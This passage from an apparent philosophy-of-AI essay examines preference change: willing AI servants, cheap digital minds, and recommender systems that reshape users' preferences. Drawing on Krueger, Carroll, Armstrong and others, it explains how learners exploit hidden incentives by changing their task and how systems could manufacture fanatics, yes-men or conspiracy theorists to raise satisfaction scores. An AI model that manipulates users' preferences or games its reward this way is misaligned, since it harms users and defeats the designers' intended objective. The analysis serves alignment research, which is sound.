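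The usual objection is that the same reasoning would permit engineering human servants, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the intuition that this would be wrong, but argues that the main ethical theories either fail to explain why or give an explanation that does not apply to robots. On Kant's view, a creature that can set its own ends does nothing wrong by choosing to do laundry, and it would be wrong to stop it. If it cannot set its own ends, using it is no worse than using a washing machine. Followers of Aristotle may say that engineering diverts human beings from their natural function, but a robot's only function is the one its designers give it.

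Another objection is that a life spent doing laundry is a poor one. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Petersen agrees that it would be wrong to turn a Socrates into a fool, but building a laundry robot need not replace anybody, since the alternative might be no robot at all. Petersen finds it hard to believe that adding one contented life makes the world worse, because then every dolphin's birth would make it a little worse too. He admits that this step is controversial, because it is the main premise in an argument for what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

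Desire theorists disagree about whether building the robot benefits it. Suppose it wants clean laundry with strength 8 and always has some. On the simple theory, it scores +8. On antifrustrationism, it scores 0, and a single day without clean laundry would make it worse off than if it had never existed. On Dietz's choice-relative theory, its designers cannot count its satisfaction as a benefit when they decide whether to build it, but a customer who later brings it shirts to wash does benefit it. None of these theories implies that creating the robot violates a desire it already had.

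Petersen thinks the designers have further duties. If disposable clothing made laundry unnecessary, it would be wrong simply to deny the robot its purpose. If the robot reasoned itself out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery, though he expects good designers would make that desire as hard to give up as food or sex is for people. He also warns that people who stand to gain from willing servants have an incentive to find arguments like his convincing.

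### Self-respect and autonomy

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers chose. They worry most about the temptation to build such an AI with a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. An AI that would gladly die to save someone a minor inconvenience fails to recognise that it matters as much as that person does. Their demand for freedom goes further than Petersen's caveat that a robot should be allowed to leave if it changes its mind, because they want designers to ensure that it can change its mind.

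In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) extends the objection to servants who are never asked to die. To make the case as favourable to servitude as he can, he imagines AI servants that enjoy their work, do nothing immoral, could leave at any time and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, by which he means their capacity to govern themselves.

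Part of Bales's argument is that all of an AI servant's desires derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he likes. She seems to lack self-respect and, for that reason, not to govern herself fully. But even she has some desires that don't derive from her husband's, while the AI servant has no desires of its own.

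The other part is about where the desires came from. Parents, evolution and physical laws also shape people without their consent, so Bales needs to explain how the designers differ. One explanation, from Mele, is that a creator compels a being if it implants desires that the being is practically unable to shed. People may be unable to shed their desire for food, but unlike a mere servant, they have many other desires that they can revise. Bales prefers to say that the designers disrespect the servant's agency by directing all of it toward their own wishes.

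Bales's argument about derived desires works best for a servant that wants whatever its owner wants. But Petersen's robot loves laundry for its own sake, and would still love it if people no longer needed their clothes washed, so Bales can object only to how and why its designers gave it that desire. That objection is less certain, because the robot might have had exactly the same desire by chance.

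One might also reply that the servant has no complaint, since the alternative was not to exist. Bales answers that an action can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her even if she enjoys the meal just as much. But the wife had a preference about her dinner, and a being that does not yet exist cannot have preferences. The philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a closer case, in which a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life is worth living. Unlike Petersen's robot, though, the child will presumably grow up wanting to be free.

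Bales explains why creating willing servants is still wrong by treating autonomy as one of the central goods of a life, whether or not the being wants it, which is an objective-list claim. A desire theorist can agree that creating them is immoral, but has to accept that a servant whose desires are all satisfied is doing very well.

The distinction between altering desires and designing them may not be sharp in practice. Bales notes that if machine learning changes an AI's desires during training, the process might amount to brainwashing. Whether it does depends on when during training the AI first becomes someone whose desires could count, and nobody knows how to tell when that happens.

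### Digital minds with cheap preferences

Petersen discusses one robot at a time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), consider what would happen if people could make and copy such beings cheaply. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. A digital mind might qualify, for example, because it runs much faster than a brain, because it costs very little to maintain, or, on a preference-satisfaction theory, because it has very strong preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

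Suppose that the money Ruth spends on lessons and strings would run a thousand digital minds for the same period, and that each mind has only one desire, of strength 8, which is for a certain counter in its memory to show a seven. Satisfying Ruth's ambition adds 8 to the total, while satisfying the digital minds adds 8,000. If morality requires the greatest total, Ruth should give up the violin to pay for them. The arithmetic resembles that of Zinke's machine, but nobody's mind has been altered to produce it, so wishes against tampering don't protect Ruth. Her only complaint is that she has lost her lessons, and it counts for at most 16 points.

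Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise by comparing three policies, which are giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans the rest. The third policy is almost as good as the second by the utilitarian standard. It might also be nearly as good for humans as the first, if digital minds had made the economy so large that 0.01 per cent of it was still a fortune.

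Someone who holds the reactive view can deny that there is any reason to create these minds for their own sake, since none of them wants anything until it exists. But that is no argument against looking after them once they have been built. If a thousand of these minds had counters that showed the wrong number, each would have a frustrated desire of strength 8, and on nearly every version of the theory that would be bad for it. The people who choose what such minds will want therefore also determine what everyone else may later have to provide for them.

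## How a system that maximises satisfaction comes to change its users

The designers of a digital mind would choose its desires, but a system whose training rewards it for keeping its users satisfied over a long period can change their desires without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose the makers of a practice app score it by adding up the stars that pupils like Ruth give it each day for a year. At first the app picks exercises almost at random. After each round, the training software compares the totals and makes the app more likely to repeat whatever preceded high ones. Some pupils get difficult studies that serve their ambition to play well. They find the work frustrating and give 3 stars a day, for a total of 1,095. Others get only easy tunes. They resent this for a month and give 1 star a day, but then their ambition fades and they give 5 stars a day for the remaining 335 days,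 for a total of 1,705. The software therefore shifts the app towards easy tunes.

The app can change its users' ambitions even if its program never refers to ambition, and its makers may have expected it to earn high ratings by teaching well. It is enough that the exercises affect users' tastes and those tastes affect their ratings, as long as the training covers a long enough period for the later ratings to outweigh the early complaints.

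### Hidden incentives, fanatics and yes-men

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that selects content to get clicks can get more of them by making people's preferences more predictable, as well as by learning what they already like.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the possibility experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They consider a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. Inflammatory articles, for example, may drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform readership. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the audience as a form of cheating, because the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it. They accept some changes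 that an algorithm causes in its own data, though, such as when a collision alarm helps prevent the collision it predicted.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited training. One of their tests shows how easily a learner can start responding to a hidden incentive. The learner has to predict two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. An ordinary learning algorithm keeps guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies of the learner side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced learners that made the bad guess and did better in later rounds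 because of it. The measure of success had not changed, but copies were selected by how well they were doing at the end of an interval, which favoured those that had made their own later rounds easier.

In a simulated news service, the same training scheme made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that a change in training can amplify it. They also tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

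They add that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences would do better by keeping people away from good arguments that might change their minds.

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a more powerful system, which is meant to satisfy human preferences but can also determine them, for example with drugs or extreme propaganda. It might produce an engineered fanatic, who wants only what the system can most easily supply. Armstrong hoped to detect this by rescaling the scores the system gets for satisfying each preference. Suppose the system can score 10 if a woman wants stamps and 8 if she wants coins, so it turns her into a stamp fanatic. If we double all the scores for coins, it will turn her into a coin fanatic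 instead. If it could not influence her preferences, rescaling would not change what it did for her. A result that depends heavily on such arbitrary choices is therefore a sign of manipulation.

The system could also produce a yes-man, a user who agrees to whatever it suggests. A yes-man is useful on almost any scoring scale, so the test does not detect him. Under the simple desire theory, nothing is wrong with his life either, since he always gets what he has just agreed to want.

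### A decision problem in which the preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a general mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has four parts:

- a set S of states that the world can be in;
- a set A of actions that the system can take;
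- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives each such step a number.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the system acts for n steps, n is its horizon, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, which means the average over chance outcomes, weighted by their probability. The total is

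R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Because R stays the same throughout, the model contains only one standard for judging what happens.

A dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of the user's possible cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′ | θ). The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the user's next cognitive state. When the app sets Ruth an easy tune, it can change both what she plays and what she wants to play.

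Different reward functions can now give the same step different numbers. We can ask, for example, how the ambitious Ruth would rate an afternoon of easy tunes that takes place after she has lost her ambition. We could keep a single reward function by listing Ruth's wants among the facts about the world, but Carroll and colleagues argue that we would still have to decide which Ruth's judgement this function records at each step. The obvious choice is Ruth as she is at that moment, but that is only one of several possible standards.

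The paper defines a cognitive state broadly, as anything in the user that affects how they evaluate a step. This includes beliefs, moods and hunger, because the techniques that infer people's preferences from their behaviour do not separate these things well. A man who refuses breakfast because he has just eaten may look like a man who no longer likes breakfast. The paper says that a change of this kind should not normally count as a change of preference, but its model counts it as one if the technique cannot tell the difference.

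If some policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, the designer can choose it. If there is no such policy, the DR-MDP is called normatively ambiguous. The designer must then settle whose preferences count by choosing an objective, U, which gives a value to the whole history of states, cognitive states and actions.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it doesn't, he returns to his natural state or stays in it. In his natural state, Bob rates a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100.

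Bob starts in his natural state. The table gives the totals for never showing him the material and for always showing it, over two steps and three steps. In every row, any mixture of the two policies does worse than the better of the two.

| Preferences used to judge every step | Never, 2 steps | Always, 2 steps | Never, 3 steps | Always, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
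| Those he has at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The system should never show Bob the material if we judge by his initial preferences, and should always show it if we judge by his final ones. If we judge each step by his preferences at the time, the answer depends on the number of steps. Showing the material scores −100 at the first step, because Bob still hates what he sees, and 100 at each later step. Over n steps, always showing it gives −100 + 100(n − 1) and never showing it gives 10n, so converting him gives the higher total when there are three or more steps. Once converted, Bob is satisfied in the sense that the system is giving him what he now wants.

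Optimising for initial preferences is less safe than it may seem, because it protects whatever Bob happens to want when the process begins. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to lead him back if he drifts away by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

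Someone could defend the standard of current preferences by saying that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. A proactive desire theorist, who thinks that people benefit from gaining satisfied desires, has a reason to agree. But adding the numbers makes sense only if a point means the same to both Bobs, which is as doubtful here as it was for Paul the artist and Paul the banker. Another objection is that the natural Bob should have rated conversion far enough below −100 to outweigh all the enthusiasm that would follow. The reply is that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two could keep answering each other this way indefinitely.

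Another of their examples is more damaging to the standard of counting current preferences. In his original state, a user rates a step 5 if the system leaves him alone and 0 if it influences him. Once influenced, he rates them 25 and 20. In both states he would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and influencing him twice before leaving him alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The standard therefore favours a policy that the user opposes in either state, only because he rates everything higher after the change. The same pattern of attitudes brings Bykvist's two principles about welfare into conflict.

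### Longer and shorter horizons

Converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so an obvious remedy is to build systems that do not look far ahead. A system with a short horizon cannot learn strategies that take longer than that horizon to carry out. It may also have too little time for the gains from changing someone to make up for the losses.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this loss of reward for a simple class of models, which have only two sets of preferences, no element of chance and a change of preferences that cannot be undone. Suppose the new preferences are easier to satisfy, in the sense that the long-run average reward the system could obtain after the change, judged by the new preferences, is higher than the best average it could obtain without the change, judged by the old ones. If the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises satisfaction by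 current preferences will then bring about the change, because the loss is fixed but the benefit grows with every further step. A change that loses 1,000 points and then gains one point a step breaks even after a thousand steps.

Short horizons also have a drawback, because they exclude the later harms of influence too. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system that considers only the next click will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube reportedly explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait.

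In a further example, the effect of the horizon reverses. If the system leaves a user alone, it earns 1 point a step. If it influences him, it loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Leaving him alone | Influencing him | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Leave him alone |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence him |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence him |
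| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Leave him alone |

Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would make this system start influencing the user, and lengthening it to 20 would make it stop. Different kinds of influence also increase the system's reward over different ranges of horizon length. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough for the system to learn that addicted users come back more often.

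It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A recommender may choose only the next video but pick the one with the longest predicted viewing time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That prediction depends on what the system will recommend afterwards. If engineers keep retraining it on data from its latest version, each version can improve on the long-run results of the one before. Carroll and colleagues argue that with sufficiently accurate predictions this process would arrive at the best long-horizon policy, even though each choice taken alone is short-sighted. Real recommenders make noisy predictions about a changing audience, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy. Similarly, in one experiment by Krueger and colleagues, some learners that were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward gave it up to increase their reward in the next round.

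### Eight standards

Since no horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues turn to the objective itself. They measure influence against a baseline, which is the course the user's preferences would take if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the preferences depart from that baseline. This definition is broader than the everyday idea of an incentive because it includes side effects, so a system can have an incentive in this sense even if it gains nothing from the change.

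They compare eight objectives, each based on a different view of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each step judged by the user's preferences at that step | It favours moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The total, with every step judged by the user's preferences at the end | It gives no weight to objections the user had earlier, and favours converting Bob even if there is only one step |
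| Initial reward | The total, with every step judged by the user's preferences at the start | It can lock those preferences in, or leave the user miserable for the sake of a goal they have given up |
| Natural shifts reward | The total, with each step judged by the preferences the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing | It gives up on helping people to improve on those preferences, and can still change the ones they actually have |
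| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of the user's preferences as it would have been | It may leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, judged by current preferences | It favours clickbait and is bad at anything that takes planning |
| Privileged reward | The total, judged by one set of preferences that the designer treats as correct | The designer has to know which set that is, and satisfying it may still change the user |
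| ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user could come to have, and no other such policy may be better by one set and at least as good by the rest | A single dissenting set of preferences can rule a policy out, which often leaves only inaction |

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". In the paper's example, a person called Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become and the teacher Taylor might become disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying undecided is worst, and so does Taylor now. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career.

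A system that evaluates everything by a user's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, because replacing a preference can be a way to satisfy the original one. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the system makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two. Judged by his original preference, his situation improves from −1 to 0. But Charlie now wants three units and worries about his health, so he rates it at −5. A system that used natural shifts reward would do the same, because Charlie would still want two units if nobody had interfered.

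Each objective resembles a position in philosophy. Real-time reward scores each part of a life by the desires the person has during it, the method on which Paul is better off as a banker. Initial reward is close to Parfit's present-aim theory, on which a person's present aims determine what it is rational for them to do. Natural shifts reward resembles the proposal to judge Ruth's love of the ukulele by the standards she would have had if her teacher had left her alone. Constrained real-time reward resembles the world-directed utilitarianism that Zinke describes, since the system may satisfy preferences only by changing things other than the preferences themselves. Privileged reward corresponds to Brandt's and Railton's appeals to what a person would want under ideal conditions. Myopic reward resembles theories that count only present desires, but it is narrower, because a present desire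 can be about the distant future.

The two remaining objectives match opposite sides of a dispute about nudges, which are small changes that steer people's choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. This is the idea behind final reward. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may itself cause the favourable judgement, and suggested requiring people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his suggestion to long sequences of actions and to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

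### What the comparison supports

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is mainly five small examples, including those of Bob, Charlie and the misleading headlines. Another is about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. For each example, they work out the best policy under each objective and mark it as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to assess. They say that these marks are their own judgments and that readers may disagree.

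Five of the objectives (real-time, final, initial, natural shifts and myopic reward) receive at least one mark of "unacceptable". If we accept the marks, none of these five is safe everywhere, since a single counterexample is enough to rule that out. The authors grant that there is nothing wrong with privileged reward if the designer picks the right preferences, but they object that nobody knows how to do this for a complex setting.

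The evidence that the two remaining objectives are too cautious is weaker. Constrained real-time reward selects inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD selects it in four, but the paper marks inaction in those cases as acceptable or roughly acceptable. The examples therefore show that these objectives often recommend doing nothing, but not that doing nothing is a mistake. Showing that requires considering systems meant to change people, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. The complaint is convincing for those systems, because ParetoUD gives a veto to every set of preferences that the user could reach under any policy, including a terrible one. If a practice app could make Ruth hate music, the preferences she would then have could veto her violin lessons.

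There is also a more general argument, based on the remaining example. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her in peace. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left in peace at 10. Once energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left in peace at −100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana and that the system should not convert Bob. If they are right, no general rule that uses only the structure of the problem and the numbers can be correct in both cases.

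This argument leaves open whether a rule with more information would succeed. The obvious information to add is how Bob and Diana feel about the change in their preferences and the means used to bring it about. In a DR-MDP, a reward function evaluates actions and states of the world but cannot directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. The model therefore cannot directly express the higher-order preferences that Franklin and colleagues use to separate permissible changes from manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Adding such preferences might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but a system could then have an incentive to change those preferences too.

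The paper also assumes that the designer knows every set of preferences a user could have and how each action changes them. This strengthens the conclusion in one respect, because choosing a standard remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. But toy examples cannot show how often real systems face such choices, or how much influence those systems have. The authors are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of what would be best.

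The link to existing systems also depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished responses, then train the system to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because the raters judge a response after it has had its effect on them. If a whole response is treated as a single step, this training looks more like myopic reward. In either case, the raters are often not the users, so the direct incentive is to influence the raters.

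### Preferences in layers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, likewise treat the user's preferences as part of what a system changes, but divide them into layers, from short-term wants at the surface down to practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, and a single number for each step would not show this. For example, an app might satisfy Ruth's wish for an easy evening while weakening her idea of herself as a violinist.

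Asking people for their preferences can also change those preferences, since the answers depend on wording. Patients may answer differently, for example, when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate. This is a difficulty for the DR-MDP, which assigns each cognitive state a definite reward function. If people partly make up their preferences as they answer, a system that keeps asking for ratings influences its users even before it acts on the answers.

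Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should regulate how a system affects the development of people's preferences, instead of maximising the satisfaction of fixed ones. Among other things, they want preferences to develop coherently, with the person's reflective endorsement and within limits that guard against manipulation. These aims are sensible, but designers would still need to choose a standard. Ruth's wish for easy evenings conflicts with her ambition to play well, and a system could make her preferences coherent by weakening either one. If she would come to endorse either result on reflection, her endorsement would not settle which preference the system should weaken.

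## Whether observation can show which preferences a system serves

Suppose Ruth joins a service that offers essays and short video clips, and she rates each item from 0 to 1. At first she would give a typical essay 0.9 and a typical clip 0.3. The service shows her equal numbers of each, so her average rating is 0.6. A year later it is 0.9. An "essay service" could achieve this by detecting that she enjoys essays and showing her nothing else. A "clip service" could achieve it by showing her clips until she enjoyed them enough to rate them 0.9, by which time she would give an essay only 0.4.

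Both services get the same satisfaction score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that ordinary measures of engagement don't account for changes in preference. A system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still seem to perform well as long as the person stayed engaged. Looking at what each service shows doesn't help either. Ruth's feed is full of clips that she rates at 0.9, but a good service would give the same kind of feed to someone who had loved clips from the start.

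### Data that would separate the two services

The clip service hardly ever shows Ruth an essay, so it has no recent ratings of essays from her. Its makers could collect some by occasionally showing her an item picked at random. They would find that she now rates essays 0.4 and clips 0.9, whereas a user of the essay service with the same original tastes would rate essays 0.9 and clips 0.3. The makers have to look at essays and clips separately, because the average ratings over equal numbers of both would be nearly the same, at 0.65 for the clip service and 0.6 for the essay service.

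Random choice also guards against confounding, which occurs when something influences both what a system shows and how people respond. If a service shows essays mainly on quiet mornings, when Ruth enjoys everything more, her ratings will make essays look better than they are. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026), analysts of such data usually assume that they have recorded everything that could confound the result, randomise deliberately, or settle for a range of possible answers. Complete records are not enough if the analysis ignores part of them. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that many standard practices do this, and that even A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on different users, can introduce confounding.

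Ruth's ratings of random items show what she likes now, but not whether she has changed. The makers would also need a record of her earlier preferences, such as her ratings of random items in her first week. If she gave essays 0.9 then and gives them 0.4 now, either her taste or her use of the scale has changed. The service may have played no part in the change, since she might have started a tiring job and lost patience with long reading.

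A comparison group deals with this problem. The makers could randomly assign some people to the clip service and others to no service, and measure everyone's tastes at the start and end of the year. If the average rating for essays falls from 0.9 to 0.4 among the users and from 0.9 to 0.8 in the comparison group, the service caused 0.4 of the users' 0.5 drop. That 0.4 is the induced preference shift. It is an average, so it doesn't show how much of Ruth's own change the service caused.

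It is less obvious what the comparison group should do instead. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could take in all the available content. Since nobody can, they use a feed of random items to approximate having no recommender, and call the changes under it natural preference shifts. But a random feed also influences preferences. If nine in ten items in the library are clips, about nine in ten items in the feed will be too, and the comparison group may come to like clips as well.

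The makers could also withdraw the service for a month and measure tastes again. If Ruth's rating of essays recovers, the clips were probably keeping it down. If it doesn't, the service may have changed her taste permanently, or something else may have changed it. Withdrawal also shows whether people miss a service. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. But missing a service does not show that it was good for them, since Parfit's addict would badly miss the injections.

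### Discovering a taste or creating one

In a harder case, Ruth liked clips all along without knowing it. She had judged them by their titles and a few poor examples, and had rated essays highly partly because she thought of herself as a reader. The clip service then showed her that she liked clips.

| Evidence | Essay service | Clip service creates a taste | Clip service reveals a taste |
|---|---|---|---|
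| Average rating of the items shown, after a year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random items in the first week | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 |
| Random items after a year | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.4, clips 0.9 | Essays 0.4, clips 0.9 |
| Comparison group after a year | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 |
| After a month without the service | Essays 0.9, clips 0.3 | Essays 0.4, clips 0.9 | Essays 0.4, clips 0.9 |

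The last two columns are identical. The comparison group does not help to distinguish them, because people who never see good clips neither acquire a taste for them nor discover one they already had.

The speed of the change is some evidence of whether the service found Ruth's taste or created it, but it is not a reliable test. If she gave 0.9 to the first good clip she saw, she probably had the taste already, whereas if it took three hundred clips, the service is more likely to have created it. But people may need months to discover that they like string quartets, and Parfit's drug creates a powerful desire with one injection.

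Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a real case of this kind. A short-video platform wanted people to go to bed, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Viewers eligible for these clips used the platform 14.75 per cent more late at night than a randomly chosen control group did, and their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues explain this as discovery. The recommender had rarely shown some viewers celebrity material, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these viewers more celebrity material.

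The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign caused the increase, but it does not show on its own that the demand already existed. A week of celebrity clips could also have created a taste that the recommender then served. The increase appeared during the campaign, which fits somewhat better with people discovering a taste they already had, but a week is long enough for someone to acquire a habit.

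In some cases there may be no fact about whether a system found an existing preference or changed one. Even if the clip service created Ruth's taste for clips, it was always true that she would enjoy them after watching enough. Saying that she liked them all along must therefore mean that she would have enjoyed them without first changing, and she may have had no settled attitude either way. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that using a recommender can help to shape a person's preferences, which behavioural economists call preference construction. If Ruth formed her view of clips by watching them, the service neither found an existing preference for them nor replaced one. That would not explain why she stopped enjoying essays, which she seemed to enjoy when she joined the service.

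### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

It would be natural to hope that enough data about Ruth's behaviour would settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it would not, unless the observer also assumes something about how rational she is. They suppose that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. This complete pattern of behaviour is the person's policy, π. The observer tries to explain it with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair of p and R fits the behaviour if

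p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes this equation true. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. If Ruth always picks clips over essays, she may prefer clips and choose well, prefer essays and reliably choose the worse option, or have no preference and pick clips mechanically.

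Because of this ignorance, a system that is supposed to give Ruth what she wants can do badly. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for her and the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever the system does, some reward function it cannot rule out gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Suppose that Ruth's reward is 1 for the kind of item she wants and −1 for the other. A service that always shows the wrong kind loses 2 points an item. A service that alternates between essays and clips loses an average of 1 point an item, whichever kind she wants, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

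People usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. One describes a person who wants nothing and has a planner that just outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so every mistake counts as a success. A sensible account of Ruth is also about as simple as its reverse, in which she wants the opposite of everything and always acts against her wants.

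These results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to include details like how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine.

Their conclusion is that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. A common assumption in machine learning, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, examine, is that people are noisily rational. They are more likely to choose an option the more useful it is to them, and a number β expresses how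 reliably they do so. For a choice between a clip and an essay, the model says that

ln(P(clip) / P(essay)) = β(U(clip) − U(essay))

where P is the probability of choosing an item and U is its expected utility. If Ruth chooses clips 88 per cent of the time, the left side is about 2. With β = 2, a clip is worth 1 more to her than an essay, and with β = 1 it is worth 2 more. With β = −2, it is worth 1 less. The model excludes this last possibility only because it assumes that β is never negative. That is reasonable, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's real mistakes are systematic, so a model that treats them as random noise can infer the wrong preferences.

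The difficulty remains even if an experimenter knows exactly what Ruth would have done without the clip service. Suppose she picks essays if it leaves her alone and clips once it has influenced her. Several accounts fit this behaviour. She may now prefer clips and be choosing rationally, or she may still prefer essays and be acting against her own preference. Armstrong and Mindermann add the odd possibility that an influence disables someone's judgement but happens to make them do just what they would now want.

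Carroll and colleagues therefore have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices before they can estimate how a recommender changes preferences. Their method trains a model on records of what a service offered and what people chose, then uses it to predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender. They tested it on simulated users, whose preferences they knew. With real users, they could check the model's predictions of choices, but not its estimates of the preferences behind them.

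### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

Ruth may also find the clip service hard to stop using, even if her tastes stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest seems to like the chips, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

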